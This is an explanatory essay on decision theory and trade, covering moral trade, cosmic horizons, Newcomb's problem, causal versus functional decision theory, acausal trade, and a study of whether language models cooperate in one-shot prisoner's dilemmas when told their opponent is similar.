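# Trade between AI systems and other agents, near and beyond reach: what decision theory must get right

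## Gains from trade, light cones and decision theories

Trade is an exchange that leaves each party better off, by its own standards, than it would have been alone. Economists usually study trade between parties who can talk, inspect the goods and take a cheat to court. Advanced AI systems may have to deal with other agents under stranger conditions. An AI may face a copy of itself choosing at the same moment, or a rival that can read its code. Some writers think it may even be able to trade with civilisations so distant that no signal will ever pass between them. Researchers analyse such dealings mostly with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Much of the literature rests on the claim that an agent's success in these dealings depends on how it makes decisions and not on what it values.

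### Gains from trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) starts with two children who would each rather eat the other's packed lunch. Swapping makes both happier, though it creates no food. People who disagree about right and wrong can also gain from trade. In one of Ord's cases, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support, even though they still disagree about guns. Such a deal requires only that they are not exact opposites on every matter and that both prefer the deal to the fallback (what each would do without it).

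Suppose that two civilisations control ten stars each. The first wants living gardens and the second wants computation. The first civilisation's stars are bright and have few planets, so each is worth 1 to the first civilisation as a garden but 2 to the second as a computer. The second civilisation's stars are dim and have many habitable planets, so each is worth 1 to the second as a computer but 2 to the first as a garden. If each civilisation uses its stars for its own purpose, each ends with 10. If each uses its stars for the other's purpose, each ends with 20, without exchanging stars or sending cargo across space.

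*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a larger-scale version in which most of society wants a fairly conventional utopia and a minority wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, and both get nearly everything they want. Superintelligent advisers would weaken some motives for trade, such as investors' disagreements about what will happen. Other motives would remain, because groups could still differ in which resources they want, where and how soon they want them, and how much risk they will accept.

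The gains can also be small. Forethought expects little from trade between parties who each want as much as possible of one specific thing and value each additional unit as much as the last, because no compromise product would satisfy both. Similar values can reduce the gains further. For example, two people who care most about worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

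Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, compares a deal with a fight. Two factions race to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human abilities, and the winner will impose its values on everything within reach. One faction wants to preserve wild ecosystems and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals. Each has an even chance of getting an outcome it values at 100 and otherwise gets 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. A compromise that removes most of the suffering but keeps the species the ecologists care about most might guarantee each faction 60. Tomasik also describes an agent that should refuse to compromise because it values a quantity of matter M at M². An even chance of getting all the matter is worth M²/2 on average, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are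 rare, but the example shows that the parties' values determine whether there is anything to gain, before it matters how they make decisions.

### How far an agent can reach

Two civilisations can strike a deal in the ordinary way only if a signal or a ship can pass between them. The future light cone of an event is the region of space and time that a signal or ship could reach from that event without travelling faster than light. Our universe is expanding, and in the standard model of cosmology the expansion accelerates forever, so some places will always remain outside the cone. In a universe of fixed size, any two light cones would eventually overlap, and any two parties could meet if they waited long enough.

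The reason is that expansion limits the total distance light can cover, however long it travels. In the long run, on the standard model, distances between unconnected groups of galaxies double about every 12 billion years. On a map that stretches with space, so that galaxies keep their places, a ray of light crosses half as much in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before: about 8.7 billion light years, then 4.3, then 2.2. The total always stays below 17.3 billion. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) does the full calculation, allowing for today's rate of expansion being somewhat above its long-run value, and puts the edge at 16.5 billion light years from Earth.

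Ord calls everything inside that edge the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the currently observable universe. About three more slip out of reach every year, and the volume shrinks by one part in 5 billion. In roughly 150 billion years the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group will be cut off from everything else.

Several distances matter for trade. Within about 8.2 billion light years, a ship or message could reach another civilisation and an answer could come back. Between there and 16.5 billion light years, signals sent today still arrive in both directions, but replies to them never do. Between 16.5 and 33 billion light years, neither civilisation can reach the other's home, though ships from both might meet somewhere in between. Beyond 33 billion light years, nothing either civilisation does from now on can affect anything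 the other can affect. A civilisation that set out billions of years ago, however, could have started from farther away and still encounter us. Ord reports that cosmologists expect the pattern of galaxies to continue much the same beyond all these distances, so there could be agents that an AI built on Earth could never meet.

Even within reach, bargaining would be slow. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups around our own, which is some 110 million light years across. Each round of talks would take 110 million years. Tomasik counts 10,000 rounds before expansion separates the members, but if separation takes 150 billion years, which is Ord's figure, there would be time for at most 1,400. Nobody at the centre could easily check whether members in a remote galaxy had kept an agreement. Tomasik concludes that rivals from one planet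 would do best to agree on their shares before the first ships leave.

All the distances assume that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, never falls. That assumption looks less secure than it did when Ord wrote. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a twenty-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading model. Govert Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) describes evidence from another large survey that the expansion is departing from the predictions, with a remote possibility that it will one day reverse. But Robert Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reported in June that the acceleration continues.

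How much this matters depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The standard cosmological model sets w at −1. For values between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates, and Ord finds that only a finite number of galaxies would ever be within reach. Above −1/3 that limit disappears, and a civilisation that kept expanding would eventually meet neighbours on every side. So a modest weakening of dark energy would move the boundary between agents who can meet and agents who cannot, but only an end to the acceleration would remove it.

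### A game played once

Each civilisation would do even better if it broke the star-swap bargain while the other kept it. Suppose each has one star to trade, and gains and losses are measured against the case where neither helps. A civilisation that cooperates uses its star for the other's purpose, so it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Defecting means keeping the star for oneself.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
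|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | +1 for each | −1 for the first, +2 for the second |
| **First player defects** | +2 for the first, −1 for the second | 0 for each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does (2 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the other defects). But if both defect, they each get 0, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

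In everyday life, people can cooperate despite the prisoner's dilemma because they will meet again. Tomasik points to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the game repeatedly and the successful ones opened by cooperating and answered defection with defection. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no second round, no reputation to protect and no court. Tomasik counts the race for the first artificial general intelligence as a one-shot dilemma, and an exchange across the cosmic horizon would be an even clearer example.

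### Newcomb's problem

Decision theories disagree about whether a rational agent must defect in a one-shot game, and the standard illustration is a one-player puzzle. Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor studied the player and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000 behind. Nobody can now change what is in the boxes.

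Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best physical effects and holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect, such as the contents of the opaque box. If the million is there with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever p is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, and counts everything the act reveals. Here the predictor's accuracy matters. Call it R, the same for players of both kinds:

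- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Players who take one box win more on average than players who take both when 2R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000. This happens when the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 50.05%, barely better than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, the averages are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a newer family of theories whose agents win the million by different reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out its main published version, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed procedure and picks the output that would lead to the best result, taking into account everywhere that the procedure runs or is predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of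 the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, unless one is broken. A good predictor has in effect already worked out the player's decision, so the player should not imagine a world in which it takes both boxes after such a predictor predicted it would take only one.

EDT and FDT agree about the boxes but disagree about another puzzle, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. On the usual reading, which some defenders of EDT dispute, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does not lower its risk of cancer. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two puzzles on the grounds that the predictor models the agent's decision and the lesion does not.

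Because of that distinction, the 50.05% threshold is enough to decide the choice for an EDT agent but not for an FDT agent. Above it, one-boxers win more on average, so an EDT agent takes one box. For an FDT agent, the source of the predictor's accuracy matters too. A predictor who is right 51% of the time because people of a certain age tend to take one box resembles the lesion more than the calculator, and it is not obvious that an FDT agent should give up $1,000 in that case.

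In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues from the causal side that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. Neal blames fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on the habit of leaving this method vague. A realistic predictor would use ordinary statistical patterns in what it learned from the player's history and from examining the player. Against such a predictor, Neal argues, the rational player takes both boxes. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the player's thoughts. If a faithful simulation of a mind would be conscious, the player could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation, whose choice does cause the filling of the box. Even a CDT agent should then take one box, so the disagreement between the two camps narrows when prediction is nearly perfect.

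Defenders of CDT usually explain the one-boxers' wealth by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Someone could just as well pay a million to anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that would not make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who can be counted on to take one box, however they reach that decision.

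The disagreement is sharper when both boxes are transparent and the player can see the million. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion, gives the orthodox view that the player should take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more. Yet almost everyone who takes one box still gets a million, and most of those who take both get $1,000. To leave the visible $1,000 behind, an agent must be updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best before it saw the boxes, even though it can now see that doing so loses it $1,000.

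Philosophers have not settled which choice is rational. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Benjamin Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued for FDT with new counterexamples to both older theories. But *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a long-running split, in which many in the rationality community, an internet-based movement concerned with clear thinking, take the theory very seriously and academic decision theorists do not. Much of this dispute can be set aside when studying trade, because both camps accept that one-boxers usually end up with more money and disagree about whether that is a reason to call them rational.

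### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot affect each other, in which each does its part because it expects the other to reason likewise. An article on LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, traces it to Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. In one of Hofstadter's games, twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, but a player gets the money only if no one else asks. If they all reason alike, the best rule is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Someone then wins about 38% of the time, whereas no one wins if they all ask.

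Acausal trade extends this to agents with different goals, who may not know that their partners exist. *Acausal trade*, the opening post of a series, models them as occupants of separate rooms. Each agent exists with some probability, acts only in its own room, and may give up some of what it wants there to produce something that another agent wants. In the terms of the payoff table, suppose that a partner exists with probability q and would certainly do its part if the agent does. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 and gains 2q on average, so cooperation is worthwhile when q is above one half. If the partner's favour were worth ten times what the agent gives up, the break-even probability would be one tenth.

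One objection to trade with agents beyond reach is that nobody has reason to care about places they can never visit. A reply on LessWrong is that people already do, as when they mourn the suffering of the long dead, but an agent that really had no such concerns would gain nothing from the trade. Another objection is that each party could let its partner commit and then back out. A good enough predictor would foresee this and not cooperate, but that reply is only as strong as the prediction. Newcomb's predictor can observe the player, whereas a partner beyond the horizon has to rely on general reasoning about what sorts of agents exist and how they think.

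It also matters whether the players can meet after they choose. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. In neither case can the players influence each other while they decide, but the players in adjacent rooms will meet afterwards. Armstrong reserves the term "fully" acausal trade for the second case, and reports that a simple method for preventing such trade works there but fails in the next room. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on the post, thought the underlying phenomenon was the same in both cases and only the circumstances differed. The distinction still helps in interpreting evidence of cooperation. An agent that cooperates with its neighbour may be thinking of their later meeting, a motive that even a strict causal decision theorist can have but that doesn't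 apply to a partner 33 billion light years away.

The claim about decisions and values can now be stated in a testable form. Suppose two civilisations both love gardens, each have ten bright stars, and each face the same distant partner, which is good at predicting and helps only those who will help in return. One civilisation follows CDT, sees that nothing it does will reach the partner, and keeps its stars, for a payoff of 10. The other reasons that the partner's choice is correlated with its own, so it helps and gets 20. If the claim is right, such differences will appear across very different kinds of interaction, and they will persist when the two civilisations want something other than gardens.

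## Two copies of one AI in a prisoner's dilemma

An exact copy of oneself is the easiest partner to predict. Suppose two rival firms each run a copy of the same AI on unconnected computers. The copies have the same code, receive the same inputs and use no randomness, and each tries to maximise the profit of whichever firm runs it. Each copy chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs its own firm 1 and earns the other firm 2, while defecting changes neither firm's profit. The payoffs are the same as in the star swap: each firm gets 1 if both copies cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one cooperates, its firm loses 1 and the other firm gains 2.

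The two copies face a dilemma only because their firms are rivals. If both copies had the goal of maximizing the total number of paperclips, whoever makes them, they would have no conflict. Identical programs have different goals only when those goals refer to the program itself or its owner, as "my firm's profit" does.

### Dominance against correlation

A CDT agent reasons that it cannot change the other copy's choice, and that defecting earns its firm 1 more whatever that choice is. In decision theorists' terms, defecting dominates, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and both firms get 0. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with higher stakes, in which two cooperators would get $1,000,000 each, but CDT agents both defect and get $1,000 each.

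Some philosophers accept that result. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, held that defecting is rational however alike the players are and however sure they are of deciding alike. His main point was that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction of the player's choice, and one way to predict it is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner is such a replica, though often a poor one. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem with the other as the predictor, and anyone who would take only one box when the predictor is reliable should also cooperate when the replica is reliable. José Luis Bermúdez later disputed that the problems are identical, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended Lewis.

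The best-known argument for cooperating relies on superrationality. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) called reasoners superrational if each is rational, assumes the others are rational, and assumes they make the same assumption about everyone else. If reasoning alone determines what to do, they will all make the same choice. Either all cooperate or all defect, and each does better if all cooperate.

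Hofstadter knew that this sounds like a belief in magic, and answered with an example from long division. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Suppose one child, with a pile of other people's sealed answers on the desk, first gets 49, then finds the mistake and corrects it to 39. The child now expects the sealed answers to be 39 instead of 49, but doesn't think they have changed. Similarly, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should expect to find that the other player cooperated.

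Superrational players consider only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both make the same choice. Fourny (2017) points out that they may therefore reach an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium because either player would gain by defecting alone, although exact copies cannot switch independently of each other.

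EDT and FDT agents both cooperate here. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate too. An FDT agent asks what the reasoning both copies share should conclude. If it concludes "cooperate", both cooperate, which is better for the agent's firm than if both defect. Leslie (1991) called this kind of influence "quasi-causing". In his example, someone with an exact double in another half of the universe can get a bird killed there just by throwing a stone at one here. Leslie granted that this is not real causation but thought it just as good for getting things done.

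The disagreement is about what a player should imagine when it considers choosing differently. A CDT agent imagines its own choice changing while the other copy's choice stays the same, so it compares outcomes that two exact copies can never reach. Defenders of CDT know that the copies will match, but they think it is still right to compare these outcomes because they show what this one act would cause.

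Neal's argument that a CDT agent should take one box if it might be the predictor's simulation does not apply to the twin dilemma. Whichever copy the agent is, cooperating lowers its own firm's payoff by 1 and causes nothing that benefits that firm.

### How alike the players must be

Copies in the real world will often differ a little. One may receive a differently worded message, draw different random numbers or run a later version of the software. Suppose that the other player makes the same choice with probability p, whichever choice that is, and the opposite choice otherwise. The average payoffs are:

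- cooperate: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1
- defect: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p

Cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting when p is greater than 3/4. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff is 0.8 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting. At p = 0.6, it is 0.2 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, then p must exceed (1 + c/b)/2, which matches a formula in Lewis. When cooperating means giving up a thousand so that the other player gets a million, the threshold is 50.05%, the same as in Newcomb's problem. Hofstadter's game paid $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $5 to a lone defector while the cooperator got nothing. The same comparison gives a threshold of 5/7, or about 71%.

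A high rate of agreement is not always a reason to cooperate. Suppose that 90% of a population always defects and the rest always cooperate. Two strangers from this population make the same choice 82% of the time, which is above 3/4. But a cooperator meets another cooperator only 10% of the time, so cooperating is a bad idea. Lewis's definition accounts for this by averaging the chance of a match for cooperators (10%) with the chance for defectors (90%), which gives 50%, the same as a coin flip.

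The threshold of 3/4 is also easier to meet than it looks, because even a stranger who flips a coin matches the agent's choice half the time. If the other player is either an exact copy or a coin-flipper, a match rate of 3/4 requires only an even chance that it is a copy. An FDT agent cares about the chance of facing a copy, because only an opponent who shares its reasoning will change its choice when the agent does.

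Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, who each sent in a single choice to play against all nineteen others. Each would have won $57 if all had cooperated. Instead, fourteen defected and won $43 each, while the six cooperators won $15 each. A cooperator's choice matched those of 5 of the 19 others, and a defector's matched 13. Several defectors gave the dominance argument. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reported mostly had motives other than superrationality. One flipped a coin, another didn't want to be known as a defector in an international magazine, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. The poll was informal, but it suggests that being clever and facing the same problem does not make people good replicas of one another.

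Similar reasoning can also lead everyone to a bad outcome. In a game that Hofstadter credits to the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If the others act independently, holding back earns more on average than pushing only when each of the other nineteen holds back with a probability above about 89%. A player with a slight doubt may realise that the others probably share it, which increases the doubt until pushing seems the only sensible choice. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and noted that cleverer players would fall into it faster.

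### Cooperation without kindness

An LDT agent can cooperate with its copy without caring about it. In Nate Soares's examples, a paperclip maximiser that follows LDT cooperates in a one-shot dilemma because it gets more paperclips that way, not because it is fond of cooperation or of other LDT agents. The same agent defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does, and defecting earns 2 instead of 1. The agent would also take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where someone had filled the opaque box without trying to predict anything.

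An LDT agent cooperates only if the other player's choice depends on its own, so that the other player would have defected if the agent were going to defect. Being nice, or even certain to cooperate, is not enough to get the agent's cooperation.

Soares allows one exception. Suppose that 10% of the opponents an agent might face are cooperate-rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that cooperates with everyone earns 1 every time. An agent that exploits the rocks earns 2 from each rock, but the other opponents defect against it, so the best it can do against them is to defect and get 0, for an average of 0.2. An agent that cares only about paperclips therefore does better by cooperating with rocks.

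With these payoffs, being kind to rocks is worthwhile when more than half of the opponents judge agents in this way. Opponents with more to offer count for more. The exception thus depends on which other agents exist, and an agent that expected few such judges would go back to exploiting the rocks.

### When caring removes the dilemma

The twin dilemma is a first test of the claim that success depends on how agents decide and not on what they value. Two CDT agents get 0 each and two LDT agents get 1 each, whether the copies want profit, gardens or paperclips for themselves. This assumes that neither copy values what the other receives.

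Suppose instead that a CDT agent values each unit that goes to the other player at w times a unit for itself. Cooperating costs it 1 and gives the other player 2, which it values at 2w. So it gains by cooperating whenever w is above 1/2, whatever the other player does:

- if the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 1 + w and defecting is worth 2 − w
- if the other defects, cooperating is worth −1 + 2w and defecting is worth 0

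Above 1/2, cooperating is now the dominant choice. Two such agents get 1 each, with no need for correlation, prediction or a new decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, recommends this route in *On Functional Decision Theory*. To build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. He also thinks evolution may have solved such problems this way, by shaping what creatures want instead of how they reason.

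So an agent's values can produce the cooperation that decision theory was supposed to produce. The two solutions give different results when the opponent is not a copy. The table shows what each kind of agent earns for its own firm, excluding any satisfaction it takes in the other firm's gains.

| Opponent | Selfish CDT agent | Selfish LDT agent | CDT agent with w above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | +1 | +1 |
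| Always cooperates | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The caring agent values the other firm's gain of 2 more than its own loss, so it doesn't regard the −1 as a mistake, though its owners might. A firm that wants its AI to maximise the firm's profit cannot also make it care much about a competitor, so the firm can't adopt the caring solution. An agent whose values are already settled can't adopt it either. A paperclip maximiser, for example, gains nothing by its own standards when another agent gets a garden.

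The more an agent gives up by cooperating, the more it has to care about the other player. In general, w must exceed c/b, so if cooperating takes 9 from the agent and gives the other player 10, the agent has to care about the other player more than nine tenths as much as about itself. Exact copies that follow LDT would cooperate even then, with no concern for each other.

Caring about others gives players no reason to leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, because nobody else benefits if they do. Schwarz accepts that the caring CDT agent would still take both boxes, but replies that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. That reply is weaker for AI systems than for people, since a program's owner or opponent can often run a copy to see what it will do.

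Caring about the twin also complicates the use of the twin dilemma as evidence against CDT. Many people feel strongly that they should cooperate with an exact copy. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defends that choice. It grants that sympathy may influence the judgement, but attributes most of it to the expectation that both copies will decide alike. In the million-dollar version, a CDT agent would cooperate if it valued a dollar for its twin at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2003) stipulates that the prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about each other's welfare, but an agent could fit that description and still care enough to cooperate in the million-dollar version. The version with a threshold of 1/2 is a better test because a CDT agent would need much more sympathy to cooperate.

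### Objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz doubts that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on how one measures performance. In any given situation, with the other player's choice already made, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, so CDT does better. FDT does better when one takes into account which situations the agents tend to end up in, since those who cooperate with their copies usually find that their copies have cooperated. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but doesn't think this makes its recommendations rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the textbooks on correct decision-making so that their children could prosper.

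Critics have also described cases where following FDT looks disastrous. Schwarz imagines someone who is sure that having children would make them miserable, and whose father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", this person would probably never have been born. They would rather exist miserably than not exist, so by following FDT they have children and are miserable. A commenter objected that the story would contradict itself if every generation always decided alike. Schwarz replied that he intended the correlation to be strong but imperfect.

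*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay on LessWrong, repeats a harsher case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted the agent would take the right-hand one, and otherwise has left it empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent finds a note saying there is a bomb on the left, and an FDT agent takes the left-hand box anyway and burns to death. Defenders answer that the policy of going left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and that the agent who burns is like a gambler who has lost an excellent bet. But the agent learns of the bomb before it chooses, and many people will find it hard to believe that taking the left-hand box is still rational.

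Neither case counts against cooperating with a copy, because both are objections to being updateless. In the twin dilemma, the copies have observed nothing about each other's choices, so they have no observation to set aside. An EDT agent cooperates there, but it declines to have children and takes the right-hand box because it already knows that it exists and where the bomb is.

A deeper objection is that FDT's central question, "what if my algorithm had a different output?", supposes something logically impossible. An algorithm with a given input has only one possible output, just as 507 divided by 13 can only be 39. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that if FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would let us derive that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square.

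Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they regard the problem as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be impossible. An FDT agent also only needs to work out how predictions of its choice would vary with that choice, and people do this fairly well in everyday life.

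The difficulty is worst when the players are similar but not identical. The LessWrong essay considers two successive versions of the AI model Claude. It argues that there is no fact about whether the newer version's output would have been different if the older version's algorithm had an output that it cannot in fact have. A defender of FDT could use the statistical correlation between the two versions instead, but FDT would then be hard to tell apart from an updateless version of EDT.

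It may be unclear whether two machines run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly where the ordinary one shows none. The machines compute the same thing if the foreign sign means "positive", but different things if it means "negative". MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that whether they share an algorithm depends on how someone interprets them. One answer is that the calculators match under a simple relabelling, which is all that functional decision theory requires. But if any relabelling is allowed, some part of the economy might by accident count as running the agent's algorithm, so a defender of the theory needs a rule to exclude such cases.

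For exact copies with the same inputs, these problems mostly disappear. Nobody has to interpret anything to see that the programs match, and if one program's output were different, the other's would be too. Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this" instead of supposing that a mathematical function had a different value, which is impossible. For near-copies, an EDT agent can still use the match rate p, which an experimenter could measure by running both players many times. An FDT agent needs to know how much of that match comes from shared reasoning, and there is no agreed way to measure that yet.

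Some people think this dispute has no right answer. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares it to an argument about the best programming language, and lists eight things "better" could mean when comparing two decision theories. It argues that once someone has said which question they are asking, there is nothing left to debate. If the question is what would happen if a miracle overrode one copy's programming at the moment of choice, defecting is better, because the other copy would be unaffected. But agents who cooperate with their copies do in fact end up richer, so cooperating is better if that is the question.

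A commenter replied with a comparison to chemistry. Before modern chemistry, people had many ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something, and it might have seemed that none was best until a far better one came along. Another commenter answered that the comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents, whereas many people who argue about decision theory seem to be looking for a fact about what is rational.

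A programmer who writes one program for both firms' computers, and wants both firms to do well, can cause them to get 1 each by making the program cooperate with its copy, or 0 each by making it defect. Even a programmer who follows CDT would make it cooperate, because writing the program physically causes both choices. It is harder to say whether an AI that already follows CDT would rewrite itself in the same way.

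## Language models told that the other player is similar

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, often deal with copies of themselves. Customers choose from a handful of leading models, so a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may well run on the same one. These copies rarely behave identically, because their instructions differ and a language model normally picks each word partly at random. An agent may know only that another agent gave the same answers as it did on, say, 95% of the questions in a long test.

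In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a number like that. They used nine models and five games, and most of their results come from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### A score from 0% to 100%

Each model received the rules of the game and an instruction to maximise its own points, and answered with a probability for each move. The payoffs were those of the twin dilemma with 1 added to every entry, which does not affect the choice. The figures below use the earlier scale. The prompt then stated that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to the model's own, meaning similar in how the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. It added that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points and had the same information. The percentage ran from 0 to 100 in steps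 of ten, with ten samples at each level.

The wording took several attempts. An early version told the model only that it was X% similar to its opponent, and models interpreted this in at least three ways. Some speculated that the similarity was in style or values, some took X as the chance that the two answers were correlated, and others as the chance that both answers came from the same probability distribution.

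When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level of stated similarity, and cooperated only slightly more as that level rose.

Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several levels.

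GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of stated similarity, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero as the similarity approached 100%. In one run at 100%, Haiku argued that both players reason identically, so both will see that defecting dominates and will defect. GPT-5.4 mini argued the same way. Both models accepted that the two players would match, but used this only to predict that the other player would defect too, much as a CDT agent does when it faces its twin.

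These results bear on the claim that success depends on how an agent decides rather than what it values. All nine models were instructed to maximise their own points. Yet when two copies of the same model are each told that the other is 100% similar, the Gemini copies get 1 point each and the GPT-5.4 mini copies get 0.

Concern for the other player, whatever the models' instructions, probably doesn't explain their cooperation. An agent that valued the other player's points at more than half its own would cooperate whether or not the prompt mentioned similarity, and the eight newer models didn't. Their written reasoning fits this too. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check it for seventeen kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent for every model, and maximising the total for both players was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as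 the stated similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of responses. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces its choice, but here it agrees with the behaviour.

### Why the threshold can be one half

A selfish agent that learns its opponent is 60% similar still has to guess what happens in the other 40% of cases. The models most often assumed that the opponent would copy their move with the stated probability and otherwise play the standard rational strategy, which is to defect. If b is the probability of copying, the average payoffs are:

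- cooperate: b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1
- defect: 0, because the opponent defects whether it is copying or not

Cooperating is therefore better when b is above 1/2. The threshold for near-copies in the twin dilemma was higher, at 3/4, because that calculation assumed that an opponent who doesn't match makes the opposite move. Under that assumption, a defector sometimes faces a cooperator and earns 2. The table compares the two assumptions.

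| Stated similarity | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns, if the opponent otherwise defects | Defecting earns, if the opponent otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku made the second assumption in a run at 80%. It put the value of cooperating at 1.6 and of defecting at 1.4 (0.6 and 0.4 on the scale used here), and it cooperated.

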